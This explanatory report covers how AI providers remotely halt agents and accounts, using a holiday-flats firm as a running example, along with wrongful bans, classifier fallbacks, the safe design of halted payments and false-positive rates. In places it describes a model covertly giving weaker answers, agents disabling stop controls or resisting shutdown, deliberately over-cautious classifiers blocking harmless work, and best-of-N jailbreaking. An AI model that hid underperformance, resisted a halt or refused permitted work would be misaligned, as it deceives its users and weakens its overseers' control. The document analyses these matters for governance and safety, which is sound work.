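# Remote Shutdown of AI Agents by Model Providers: Safety Uses, Wrongful Cutoffs and Due Process

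## What a provider can switch off, and who else can

Remote shutdown is the power of a company that hosts an AI model to stop a customer, or a customer's software, from using it. Most people who use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, don't have a copy of it. They use a hosted model, which a company called the provider runs and sells access to. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control. Customers send text to those servers over the internet and receive text in return. Since every use passes through the servers, the provider can block a single request, halt a program partway through a task, close an account or switch a model off for everyone. Each of these is a cutoff. A suspension is a cutoff that the provider can lift after a review or once the customer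 meets some condition. A ban closes an account for good unless an appeal reverses it.

The power matters more now that businesses run agents. An agent is a program in which a model plans a task, calls on other software to carry out the steps and acts on the results. One continuous run is an agent session. A deployer is the business or person who builds or runs an agent on a provider's model. The American company Anthropic states on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that this model can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents. A cutoff in the middle of a long run can leave a deployer with half-finished work, or interrupt an attacker who is using an agent to break into a network.

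### How a hosted model drives an agent

Suppose a firm with eight staff rents out holiday flats and uses an agent to read guests' emails, look up bookings, issue refunds and message the cleaners. The firm's program first sends the model a guest's email and a list of tools, which are named operations such as "look up booking" or "issue refund", with a description of the inputs each one needs. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as the booking and the amount for a €180 refund. The firm's program pays the refund through the firm's bank, then sends the model the result along with the whole conversation so far. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final reply instead of another tool call.

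Anthropic writes in its developer guide, *How tool use works*, that "the model never runs anything on its own." The provider receives the description of the refund tool, the inputs that the model produced and whatever result the firm's program reports, but not the code that moves the money. Each step the agent takes begins with a reply from the model, so the agent cannot take another step once the provider declines to answer. But the provider cannot undo a refund that the firm's program has already paid, and it learns whether the payment went through only if the program reports it correctly.

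Some arrangements shift more of this cycle to the provider. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and several rounds of work can pass there before the deployer's program receives anything. It also sells a service, Managed Agents, in which it runs the entire cycle. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session in this service as "an append-only log of every model call, tool call, and result", which the provider keeps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the deployer can still run the agent's code on its own machines. A firm that hands over the whole cycle saves a good deal of engineering but has more to lose in a cutoff.

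### The separate switches

Several things connect the flats firm to the model, and each can be switched off separately. The organisation is the firm's customer record with the provider, which holds its members, billing and keys. An account is one person's login. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request, in place of a person's login, so that the provider knows whom to serve and bill. The model version is the exact model the program requests by name. A deployer may also give each of its customers an identifier, which lets the provider tell one guest's messages from another's.

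| What goes off | What the flats firm loses | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's account | That person's chats and settings | The agent, unless it runs on that person's own key |
| The API key | The agent, from its next request | Staff logins, and programs that use other keys |
| The session | The run in progress | The agent's set-up, and any new session |
| The model version | The agent, until someone points it at another model | Accounts, keys and records |
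| One guest's identifier | Service to that guest | Service to every other guest |
| The organisation | Logins, keys and sessions together | The firm's own bookings, bank records and saved copies |

The narrowest cutoff applies to a single request. The provider can refuse the request or use a fallback, sending it to a weaker model instead. In most Claude applications, a question to Fable 5.2 that triggers the cybersecurity safeguards goes to the older Opus 4.8, but API customers must set up this fallback themselves. If the flats firm has not done so, its agent gets a refusal where an employee typing the same request into the chat window would get an answer.

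According to Anthropic's *Admin API*, a guide for administrators, a personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation, while a key that belongs to a workspace (a subdivision of the organisation) continues to work. If the firm's only programmer built the agent on a personal key and then resigned, whoever removed the programmer from the organisation would also stop the refunds.

A provider can also cut off a company's staff while leaving its agents running. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, posted in April 2026, alpinisme, a pseudonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, wrote that about 70 colleagues woke to emails suspending their Claude accounts. The company paid separately for API access, and those keys kept working. Its administrators, whose email addresses Anthropic had banned, could no longer see usage or billing, but the company still received a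 renewal bill. Nobody has confirmed the account. If it is accurate, any agents the company ran on those keys kept running while the people responsible for them could not see their usage.

Sessions are easier to lose when the provider hosts them. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session in Managed Agents permanently removes its log and the files it produced, but not the files the deployer uploaded or the agent's separate memory stores. Nobody can delete a running session until the deployer has sent an interrupt and the agent has gone idle. A firm that runs the cycle on its own computer already has the conversation there, since its program sends the full history with each request.

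Providers also routinely turn off model versions to free computing capacity for newer ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, notifying developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists these dates and warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates. A model withdrawal, which switches off a model for all its users regardless of what they did, can come without notice.

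An agent receives all of these cutoffs as error codes. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a revoked key produces a 401 error and a missing permission a 403. A retired model produces a 404, the same code as a mistyped address. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the programmer Hugo Daniel reports that when Anthropic banned him while he was working with Claude, he received a 400, the code for a badly formed request, with the message "This organization has been disabled." Software that checks only the code could easily mistake that ban for a bug.

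Identifiers for end customers exist largely so that a provider can cut off one user rather than a whole organisation. OpenAI recommends them to deployers because they reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt everyone's access. Under its rules on suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI can temporarily revoke one user's access, after human review and warnings, if the deployer has supplied identifiers. Under its harsher rules on biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block an identifier from all further GPT-5 requests and says it cannot currently unblock one, and the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. *User Profiles* describes a similar system at Anthropic, which does not verify what deployers enter about their customers. If the flats firm sends no identifiers, a guest who tries to trick the agent into writing malware looks to the provider like the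 firm itself.

### Who can stop the agent, and what each can see

The user is the person the agent serves, here a guest or a member of staff. A guest sees one conversation and has only the controls the firm chose to build, perhaps just the option to close the window.

The firm, as deployer, can stop its own program, deactivate the key or interrupt the session. It can also check whether the bank paid the refund, whether the booking exists and whether the manager approved an exception, which are the facts that matter most for judging the agent's conduct. It doesn't know what other customers are doing with the same model, but providers can pass on some of what they notice. OpenAI lets deployers retrieve safety alerts about possibly unintended data transfers or destructive activity. Each alert shows whether OpenAI registered a block on the request, though OpenAI says a recorded block does not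 confirm that the response stopped.

Many firms buy access to models through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells Claude through a service called Bedrock. The rules on who may see Bedrock traffic have already changed once. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current rules, described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps this material in its own systems for up to 30 days and may review it, but does not share it with Anthropic. AWS also offers a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data, so two firms that both use Claude through AWS may be monitored by different companies.

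According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer's access to any model, or to all of Bedrock, for breaking the terms or failing to answer its questions. AWS sends those questions to the email address on the account, which in a small firm could well belong to a former employee.

The provider can turn off every object in the table for customers who buy from it directly, and it has the widest view of how its models are used. Anthropic requires prompts and outputs from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. The provider lacks the deployer's knowledge of the business, so it may not be able to tell whether 200 refunds in an hour are due to fraud or to a burst pipe in a block of flats.

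Finally, a government can act through the provider. It usually can't observe the agent itself, so it depends on reports from the provider or others, and its orders may not match what the provider is able to switch off. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality.

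### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing consent. If the flats firm ran such a model on a computer in its office, the cycle of tool calls would be the same, but the agent's requests would not go to a provider that could refuse them. The developer could publish a better version but could not switch off the firm's copy. The user and the deployer could still stop the agent, and a government that wanted it stopped would have to deal with the firm directly.

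Few small firms own suitable hardware, though, and a company that rents it to them can also cut them off. AWS offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock and exempts them from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models, but its right to suspend access covers "any model". A firm using them there still escapes the developer's control, and it can move the same weights to another host if AWS cuts it off. A thief can move them just as easily, and no one can notice a pattern across many victims when the model runs on a private machine.

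### Two claims about the provider's power

The argument for leaving this power with providers starts with their ability to see activity across many customers. Anthropic writes in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one of them might look like an oddly worded question. Anthropic says espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only when automated checks can compare many requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it says the purpose of its monitoring is "to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". The claim to test is that a provider sees misuse across many customers and can stop it within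 minutes.

There are reasons for caution about both halves. Anthropic does not specify how fast "quickly" is. AWS describes the checks it runs on retained Fable traffic as "offline", which suggests they happen after the model has answered. Where a reseller keeps the traffic to itself, only the reseller can see activity across customers, not the company that knows the model best.

The opposing claim is that a provider can use the same power to cut off innocent people by mistake, without giving reasons or under outside pressure. Complaints about cutoffs tend to treat these faults as one problem. A single case can involve more than one, but a remedy for one may not fix the others.

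A mistaken cutoff results from a false positive, in which the provider wrongly flags a legitimate user or request as a violation. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and about 60 employees lost the tools and conversation histories they relied on for their daily work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours and that an automated system had apparently made an error. An entry in the OECD's public AI incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), also treats the suspension as a mistake. OpenAI has acknowledged on its status page that an issue caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", and it had to repair subscriptions and credits as well as logins. The remedies are more accurate detection and a quick way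 to restore access.

Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives from the automated filters on Fable 5. It sets them to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. That may be a fair trade when a false positive means that a weaker model answers one question, but it is much harder to defend when a whole company loses access.

An unexplained cutoff may be correct, but the person affected cannot tell, and so cannot contest the decision or avoid another cutoff. The employee of the agricultural company wondered whether the cause was conversations about fertiliser or about GPS satellites. Google's customers have similar complaints. One contributor to the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING* lost access a day after connecting Google's Gemini model to an outside coding tool, with a message that cited the terms of service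 but no particular term. These users needed a statement of reasons, a notice that tells the user what the provider did, on what facts and under which rule. Better detection would not have given them that information.

In a coerced cutoff, a government or another outside party compels the provider to act. The provider may have made no error about the customer and may explain the cutoff as fully as it can. Anthropic gave such an explanation in June 2026, saying that it disagreed with the order and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Appealing to the provider does little when it already agrees with the customer. Any remedy has to bind whoever gave the order, through the courts or through a law that sets when a government may demand a cutoff and what evidence it must produce.

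## How a remote halt works and what it does to a running agent

Providers can restrict a customer in many ways without closing the account. The idea of preparing a graded set of responses in advance goes back to *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do when a model turned out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity and much of their list of measures from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The list has five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on what it can do, bans on certain uses, and shutdown of the whole model.

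A developer can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts a customer can send each hour, after which people start building agents that the old cap would have stopped a few minutes into every hour. Some of the agents take part in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later after identifying the culprits. A follow-up from the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that a developer needs thresholds for using each measure and continuous logging to know when it has crossed one.

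### From a warning to a withdrawal

The table puts the main responses in order of how much the provider switches off.

| Response | Usual trigger | What the user or agent sees | When it takes effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Suspicious use that may be innocent | An email or notice, while the agent carries on | When somebody reads it | The user explains or changes course |
| Blocked request | An automated filter flags one request | A refusal, often with a category | Before or during the reply | The user rewords it or tries another model |
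| Fallback | The same | An answer from a weaker model | Within the same reply | A new conversation, or a lapse of time |
| Rate limit | Heavy use, or a cap imposed during an incident | An error asking the program to wait | At the first request over the limit | Time passes, or the provider raises the limit |
| Session halt | Trouble in one run | A run that stops partway | Before the agent's next step | The deployer restarts the work |
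| Key revocation | A leaked or misused key | A 401 error | At the next request | An administrator issues a new key |
| Account ban | A serious or repeated violation, or a false positive | A failed login, usually with an email | At the next login or request | A successful appeal |
| Organisation suspension | Violations the provider attributes to the whole customer, or a false positive | Logins and keys that all fail | At the next request from anyone | A review |
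| Model withdrawal | A fault in the model, or a government order | Errors from one model while others work | At the next request for that model | The provider restores it |

The order is only a rough guide to how much harm each response does. A rate limit could make an agent that answers guests in real time useless but barely affect one that files reports overnight. A person with years of work in one account would probably lose more from a ban than from the withdrawal of a model, which leaves the account and the other models in place.

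Most of these measures take effect only when the agent next contacts the model. If an agent has started a data transfer that takes twenty minutes, a ban in the second minute won't interrupt it. The provider will refuse the program's next request, which it sends to report that the transfer has finished. A warning is slower still, and won't stop an agent that is running while its owner is asleep.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where a failure could spread quickly, and human decisions where monitoring has missed something or the case needs careful thought. Blocks and fallbacks have to be automatic because no reviewer could read a request before the customer gave up waiting for a reply. People can decide the broader measures, although the Belo case suggests that an automated system can also take a whole company offline.

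Broader measures generally take longer to reverse. A user can reword a blocked request in seconds, while Belo waited 15 hours for a reversal. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later, first on its own services and then through cloud resellers. Anthropic had added a filter to the restored model that blocked the technique behind the government's order in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

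Earlier withdrawals were easier. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that many businesses depend on.

### Fallback on Fable 5

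Fable 5 shows how a block and a fallback work. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside the model, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic's own apps notify the user when a classifier triggers the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Biologists would have encountered them far more often, because Anthropic had chosen to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model until it could narrow the filter.

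Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that API customers who have not set up a fallback get a refusal with a reason attached. Unlike the errors that follow a ban or a revoked key, this response carries the standard HTTP success code, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. One field marks it as a refusal, and another usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A program that checks only for errors could mistake the empty reply for a finished answer.

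A developer can list up to three fallback models or leave the choice to Anthropic. The refusal stands in categories for which Anthropic recommends no fallback, and when the fallback model has reached its own rate limit. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour, to avoid the cost of attempts that would probably fail again. One flagged message could therefore lower the quality of many later steps in an agent's work.

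The disclosure is also easy to miss. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. Independent testers who wanted to know which model had done a task had to search the logs. A business that lets an agent run unattended would have to do the same, or write software to do it.

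A classifier can also stop a reply that is already under way. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output of a refused reply. If a fallback model takes over while a reply is streaming to the program, it receives the text so far but none of the tool calls. A program that acts on each tool call immediately might already have paid a bill on the first model's instruction, and the second model would carry on with no record of the payment.

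### The limits users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with another restriction, which it intended users not to notice. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on training software or AI chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which Anthropic has since changed. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well than it could. Anthropic named three methods: altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with "steering vectors", and fine-tuning a small set of its parameters. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

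Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Secrecy also makes a filter harder to evade, because people who see a refusal learn which wording failed and can keep rephrasing until something works.

But a customer who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak can't take the question elsewhere or complain about the decision. The problem is worse for agents, which build each step on the one before. An agent could spend hours building on a flawed piece of code before anyone doubted it, and the customer would pay for all of that work.

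Complaints began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters. In the apps, requests covered by the restriction now fall back to an Opus model. API customers without a fallback get a refusal with its own category, "frontier_llm".

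The critics' objections differed. Lambert objected both to the secrecy and to losing access to the best models for his work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for refusing to help competitors and thought the serious mistake was hiding the refusal. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* compares the restriction with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden limits, though imposed from outside the model, plausibly broke that commitment. If a provider can secretly impose such limits, customers can't rely on what it publishes about the model's behaviour.

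### Why a halt does not need the model's cooperation

A hosted model runs when a request reaches the provider's servers. If the provider's software rejects the request, the model doesn't run, so it produces no output that could affect the rejection. The provider can also stop the model partway through a response. Neither method requires instructing the model to stop.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to build all their controls on this pattern. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that whatever governs a model's access and actions "must sit outside the model". He traces this to a 1970s information security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

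The model's behaviour can still affect a halt in two situations. An agent with administrator rights on a deployer's computer might be able to disable a stop control on that computer, though not one on the provider's servers. And if somebody asks an agent to finish its current step and then stop, the halt depends on the agent following the instruction. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models prohibits them from resisting shutdown. Such a rule could help in both situations, but it would be unreliable when the model is being halted for misbehaving.

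### Payment 163

Suppose the flats firm has an agent pay 400 supplier invoices. For each invoice, the model makes two tool calls, one to pay it through the bank and one to record the payment in the ledger. The provider can cut the agent off between those two calls.

The provider suspends the firm just after the bank accepts payment 163, €2,400 to the laundry. When the program sends the bank's answer to the model, it gets an error instead of the call to update the ledger. The bank has now accepted 163 payments, but the ledger shows 162.

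The firm has not lost any money yet. The next morning the provider lifts the suspension, and an employee starts a new session and tells the agent to pay the outstanding invoices. The agent reads the ledger, finds no payment against invoice 163 and pays the laundry another €2,400. It then pays the other 237 invoices correctly. The firm has now made 401 payments for 400 invoices, and may not find out until someone compares the ledger with the bank statement. If 20 agents had shared the work, one suspension could have left up to 20 invoices paid but unrecorded.

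A unique code attached to each payment would make the second attempt harmless. If the bank receives the same code twice, it returns the result of the first payment without making another. The program has to build the code from details that stay the same between attempts, such as the supplier's name and the invoice number. If the model makes up a new code for each attempt, the bank will treat the second as a new payment. The bank also has to keep the code until the second attempt. A bank that kept codes for 24 hours would protect a firm through a suspension as long as Belo's, but not a firm that waited 19 days for Fable 5 to come back.

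A checkpoint is a record of progress that survives the end of the session. Before each payment, the program records that it is about to pay, and afterwards it adds the bank's reference number. On restart, it would find a reference number for invoice 163 with no matching ledger entry, and could fill in the entry without paying again. If it found a note that it was about to pay but no reference number, it would ask the bank whether the payment had gone through. The firm needs to keep these records on its own systems because it may not be able to reach the provider's servers while it is suspended.

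The firm could also close this gap by having its program pay the invoice and update the ledger in one operation, without needing a reply from the model in between. A provider's halt could then take effect only before or after both actions. A power cut could still interrupt the program between them, so the identifier would still be useful.

### Controlled stops, and when not to wait

In a controlled stop, the agent gets a little time to wrap up its work. Here it would record payment 163, leave invoice 164 untouched, save a note of its progress and then stop. That might take one or two more replies from the model. A provider could easily allow them but may not know they are needed, because it sees the tool calls without knowing how the firm keeps its books. The deployer would have to specify in advance which steps must be completed together.

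The extra time is dangerous if the agent's next action would do the harm. Suppose a fraudster has changed the bank details in the supplier list. Recording payment 163 is still harmless and even useful to investigators, but letting the agent finish the batch would send another 237 payments to the fraudster. An agent copying customer records to an outsider has no safe state worth waiting for, because each step exposes more people. The same urgency can justify halting an agent before the user has had a chance to explain.

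A provider could reduce the danger by restricting the agent while it tidies up. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on tools and on autonomy as measures separate from shutdown. In the invoice case, the provider might block further calls to the payment tool, allow calls to the ledger and end the session after 30 seconds, even if the agent hadn't finished. This would work for an honest firm with clearly labelled tools, but it would be much less reliable against an attacker, who writes the tool descriptions that the provider reads and could name a tool for stealing data "update ledger".

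An immediate halt can also harm people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths in some industries, and they want developers to arrange substitutes for safety-critical customers in advance, either weaker systems or human operators. A hospital that used an agent to route emergency calls would need a substitute ready before the halt, because instructions on how to apply for one afterwards would come too late.

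### What a halt cannot reach

A halt does not undo the agent's earlier steps, and some of them may take effect after it. If the agent had scheduled 50 payments with the bank for Friday, the bank would still make them unless the firm cancelled them.

An agent may also have started ordinary programs that run without a model. A nightly backup it set up on the firm's server will keep running after a ban, and so would a malicious program that an attacker used an agent to install. If the provider hosts the agent's tools, it can also shut down the machines they run on, but not programs the agent started elsewhere.

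A halt also leaves the agent's other credentials working. The provider can revoke the key to its model, but the bank, the email service and the booking system each issue their own, and anyone who holds those can keep using them by hand or with other software. To stop the invoice agent completely, the firm would have to revoke the agent's access to the bank, cancel any scheduled payments and look for programs it had left running.

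The work can also continue on another model if the deployer's program keeps the conversation history and sends it to a different provider or to an open-weight model on the deployer's own hardware. Many products make switching simple. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found nine that explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. Both attackers and honest customers banned by mistake can use this to keep working.

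### Stop controls in agent products

Because a provider's halt leaves so much running, the deployer also needs a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommended this, listing "interruptibility and maintaining control" among the practices for keeping agents safe, along with human approval for certain actions and automatic monitoring.

Products still vary widely in how they can be stopped. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four agents that could act on their own had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene between giving an instruction and getting the result. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents or take them out of service,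 but not halt a single run.

These figures cover what companies had published by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues did not test whether the controls worked, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections. A product may well have a stop button that its developer hasn't documented, but a manager looking for it in an emergency would also have trouble finding it. A stop button also helps only if someone notices a problem, and 12 of the 30 agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a rate limit.

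Many of these products appear to fall short of Nadella's standard. He argues that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task. He doesn't say who that person should be. But he also writes that companies remain responsible for what a model does on their behalf, whatever the provider assures them, and that organisations should control a model's access independently, which suggests he wants the customer to be able to stop it. The flats firm could not apply his rule properly on a platform that can only stop every agent at once, because halting the agent that pays invoices would also halt the one that answers guests.

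## How accounts are flagged, and how often wrongly

A cutoff for a violation usually starts with an automated flag. A service with millions of customers has too much traffic for staff to read it all, so software looks for signs of abuse and passes on what it finds. The number of innocent people who lose access depends on how reliable those signs are and how rare abuse is.

### From a signal to a decision

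Suppose a freelancer tests small companies' websites for security holes, with the owners' permission, and uses Claude for much of the work. The first flag would probably come from a content classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation. Anthropic can run several at once on the same conversation. One of them might flag the freelancer's question about getting past a login page without having access to the contract with the website's owner.

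Some content signals are much more reliable. Anthropic also computes hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for uploaded images and compares them with databases of known child abuse material, which an innocent image is very unlikely to match. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child exploitation cases. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in the databases, which is more prone to mistakes (Anthropic, 2026).

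One question seldom proves much, so a provider can also look at how someone uses an account over days or weeks. The freelancer might ask a similar question about each of forty websites in a week. That is normal work for a security tester, but an attacker looking for an easy target would do much the same.

Accounts can also share details such as a phone number. According to Anthropic's help pages, users get an error if they try to verify an account with a number that another Claude account has already used. A shared number may mean that someone has come back after a ban or is running dozens of accounts, but it may equally mean that a freelancer keeps work and private chats in separate accounts.

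Anthropic can also ban people for using Claude outside its listed countries and regions. A network address in an unlisted country is an obvious signal, but a VPN can hide it by routing traffic through another country. A provider might therefore compare the address with other clues, such as the country that issued the payment card. These clues can conflict for honest people too. The freelancer, for example, might live in Lisbon, pay with a Brazilian card and connect through a client's VPN in Frankfurt.

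Human review may be the last step, after automated systems flag an account. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) quotes a letter, apparently from Anthropic's security team, that a banned user in Georgia published. According to the letter, automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy, and a team had then reviewed them. The letter did not specify any of the signals.

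The review can't be very long in most cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At five minutes per account, reviewing them would take more than 650 people working eight hours a day, every day. Anthropic may well review accounts in batches, which makes sense for a thousand accounts that one script created in an afternoon, but less so for the freelancer, whose defence is a contract that appears in none of the signals. A reviewer who sees only those signals will tend to uphold the software's flag.

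### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. A blurry photo is enough to fail, so users get several attempts. OpenAI also asks some users for government ID and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

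It is less clear who gets asked for ID. In April an Anthropic spokesperson described "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote in June that a change to the privacy policy affected only a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that the check gave them a way to appeal the flag. The newspaper pointed out that the company's wording also allows prompts during "routine platform integrity checks". A user who receives a prompt therefore can't tell whether Anthropic suspects them of anything.

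Business customers may face fewer of these checks. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic later added business verification to its help page, which suggests that the exemption isn't complete.

An identity check works best against people who create accounts in bulk, because each new account might need another document and another face. It does little for the freelancer, because the question is whether the website's owner agreed to the test, and a passport can't show that.

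The check can also end in a ban. In April, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed four possible reasons for a ban after verification, including creating the account from an unsupported location and being under 18. The current version cites "a variety of reasons" and gives only repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service as examples, so banned users can learn less from it about why they might have lost their accounts.

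### The safety margin

When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it used cybersecurity to explain how it makes its classifiers deliberately over-cautious. Requests range from plainly innocent, such as routine coding, to plainly dangerous, such as building a chain of software exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as a request to find security holes, which could come from a defender or an attacker. The classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, plus a safety margin of slightly less suspicious requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

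Anthropic gives two reasons for blocking some harmless requests as a safety margin. First, classifiers misjudge some requests, and the margin may still catch a dangerous one that looks a little safer than it is. Second, a jailbreak that slightly shifts the boundary of what is blocked will often unlock only a harmless request within the margin. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind.

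In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million requests are dangerous. Without a margin, the filter misses 10 of them and blocks 2,000 harmless requests. Adding a margin reduces the misses to one but increases the harmless requests blocked to 20,000. The filter therefore blocks 2,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous request it stops.

Blocking requests inside the margin may be acceptable while the user still gets an answer from a weaker model, but those blocks could also count towards a ban. The freelancer works near the boundary all day and so gets blocked this way far more often than a customer who writes marketing emails. If the provider counts blocked requests when it decides whom to ban, a wider margin will make an honest security tester look more suspicious even if the tester's work hasn't changed. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post about Fable 5 whether blocks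 inside the margin count towards a ban. They should count for very little, since the company has already judged those requests to be probably innocent.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate system can flag many innocent people if abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1% of them, or 100,000, are abusive. Its system catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9.9 million. It will flag 95,000 accounts correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

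The general formula is:

wrong share of flags = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *s* is the share of abusers the system catches, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts it flags. With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.00495 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.00495), or 34%.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share |
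|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95,000 | 49,500 | 34% |
| System catches 99% of abusers | 99,000 | 49,500 | 33% |
| System wrongly flags 0.05% of others | 95,000 | 4,950 | 5% |
| Only 0.1% of accounts are abusive | 9,500 | 49,950 | 84% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth greatly reduces the share of flags that are wrong, because that rate applies to the 9.9 million people who aren't abusers. Catching more abusers barely changes that share. The last row shows why the same system can work well for one kind of abuse and badly for another. Spam accounts may be common, but people planning a serious cyberattack are presumably very rare, so an equally accurate filter for them would mostly flag people who weren't planning one.

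Human review can achieve the tenfold cut if reviewers clear nine out of ten wrongly flagged accounts, which would leave 4,950 wrong flags. At five minutes per case, reviewing all 144,500 flags would take about 12,000 hours, or six people working for a year. Reviewers would also clear some real abusers by mistake, and they would clear fewer innocent people if they had only the original signals to judge from.

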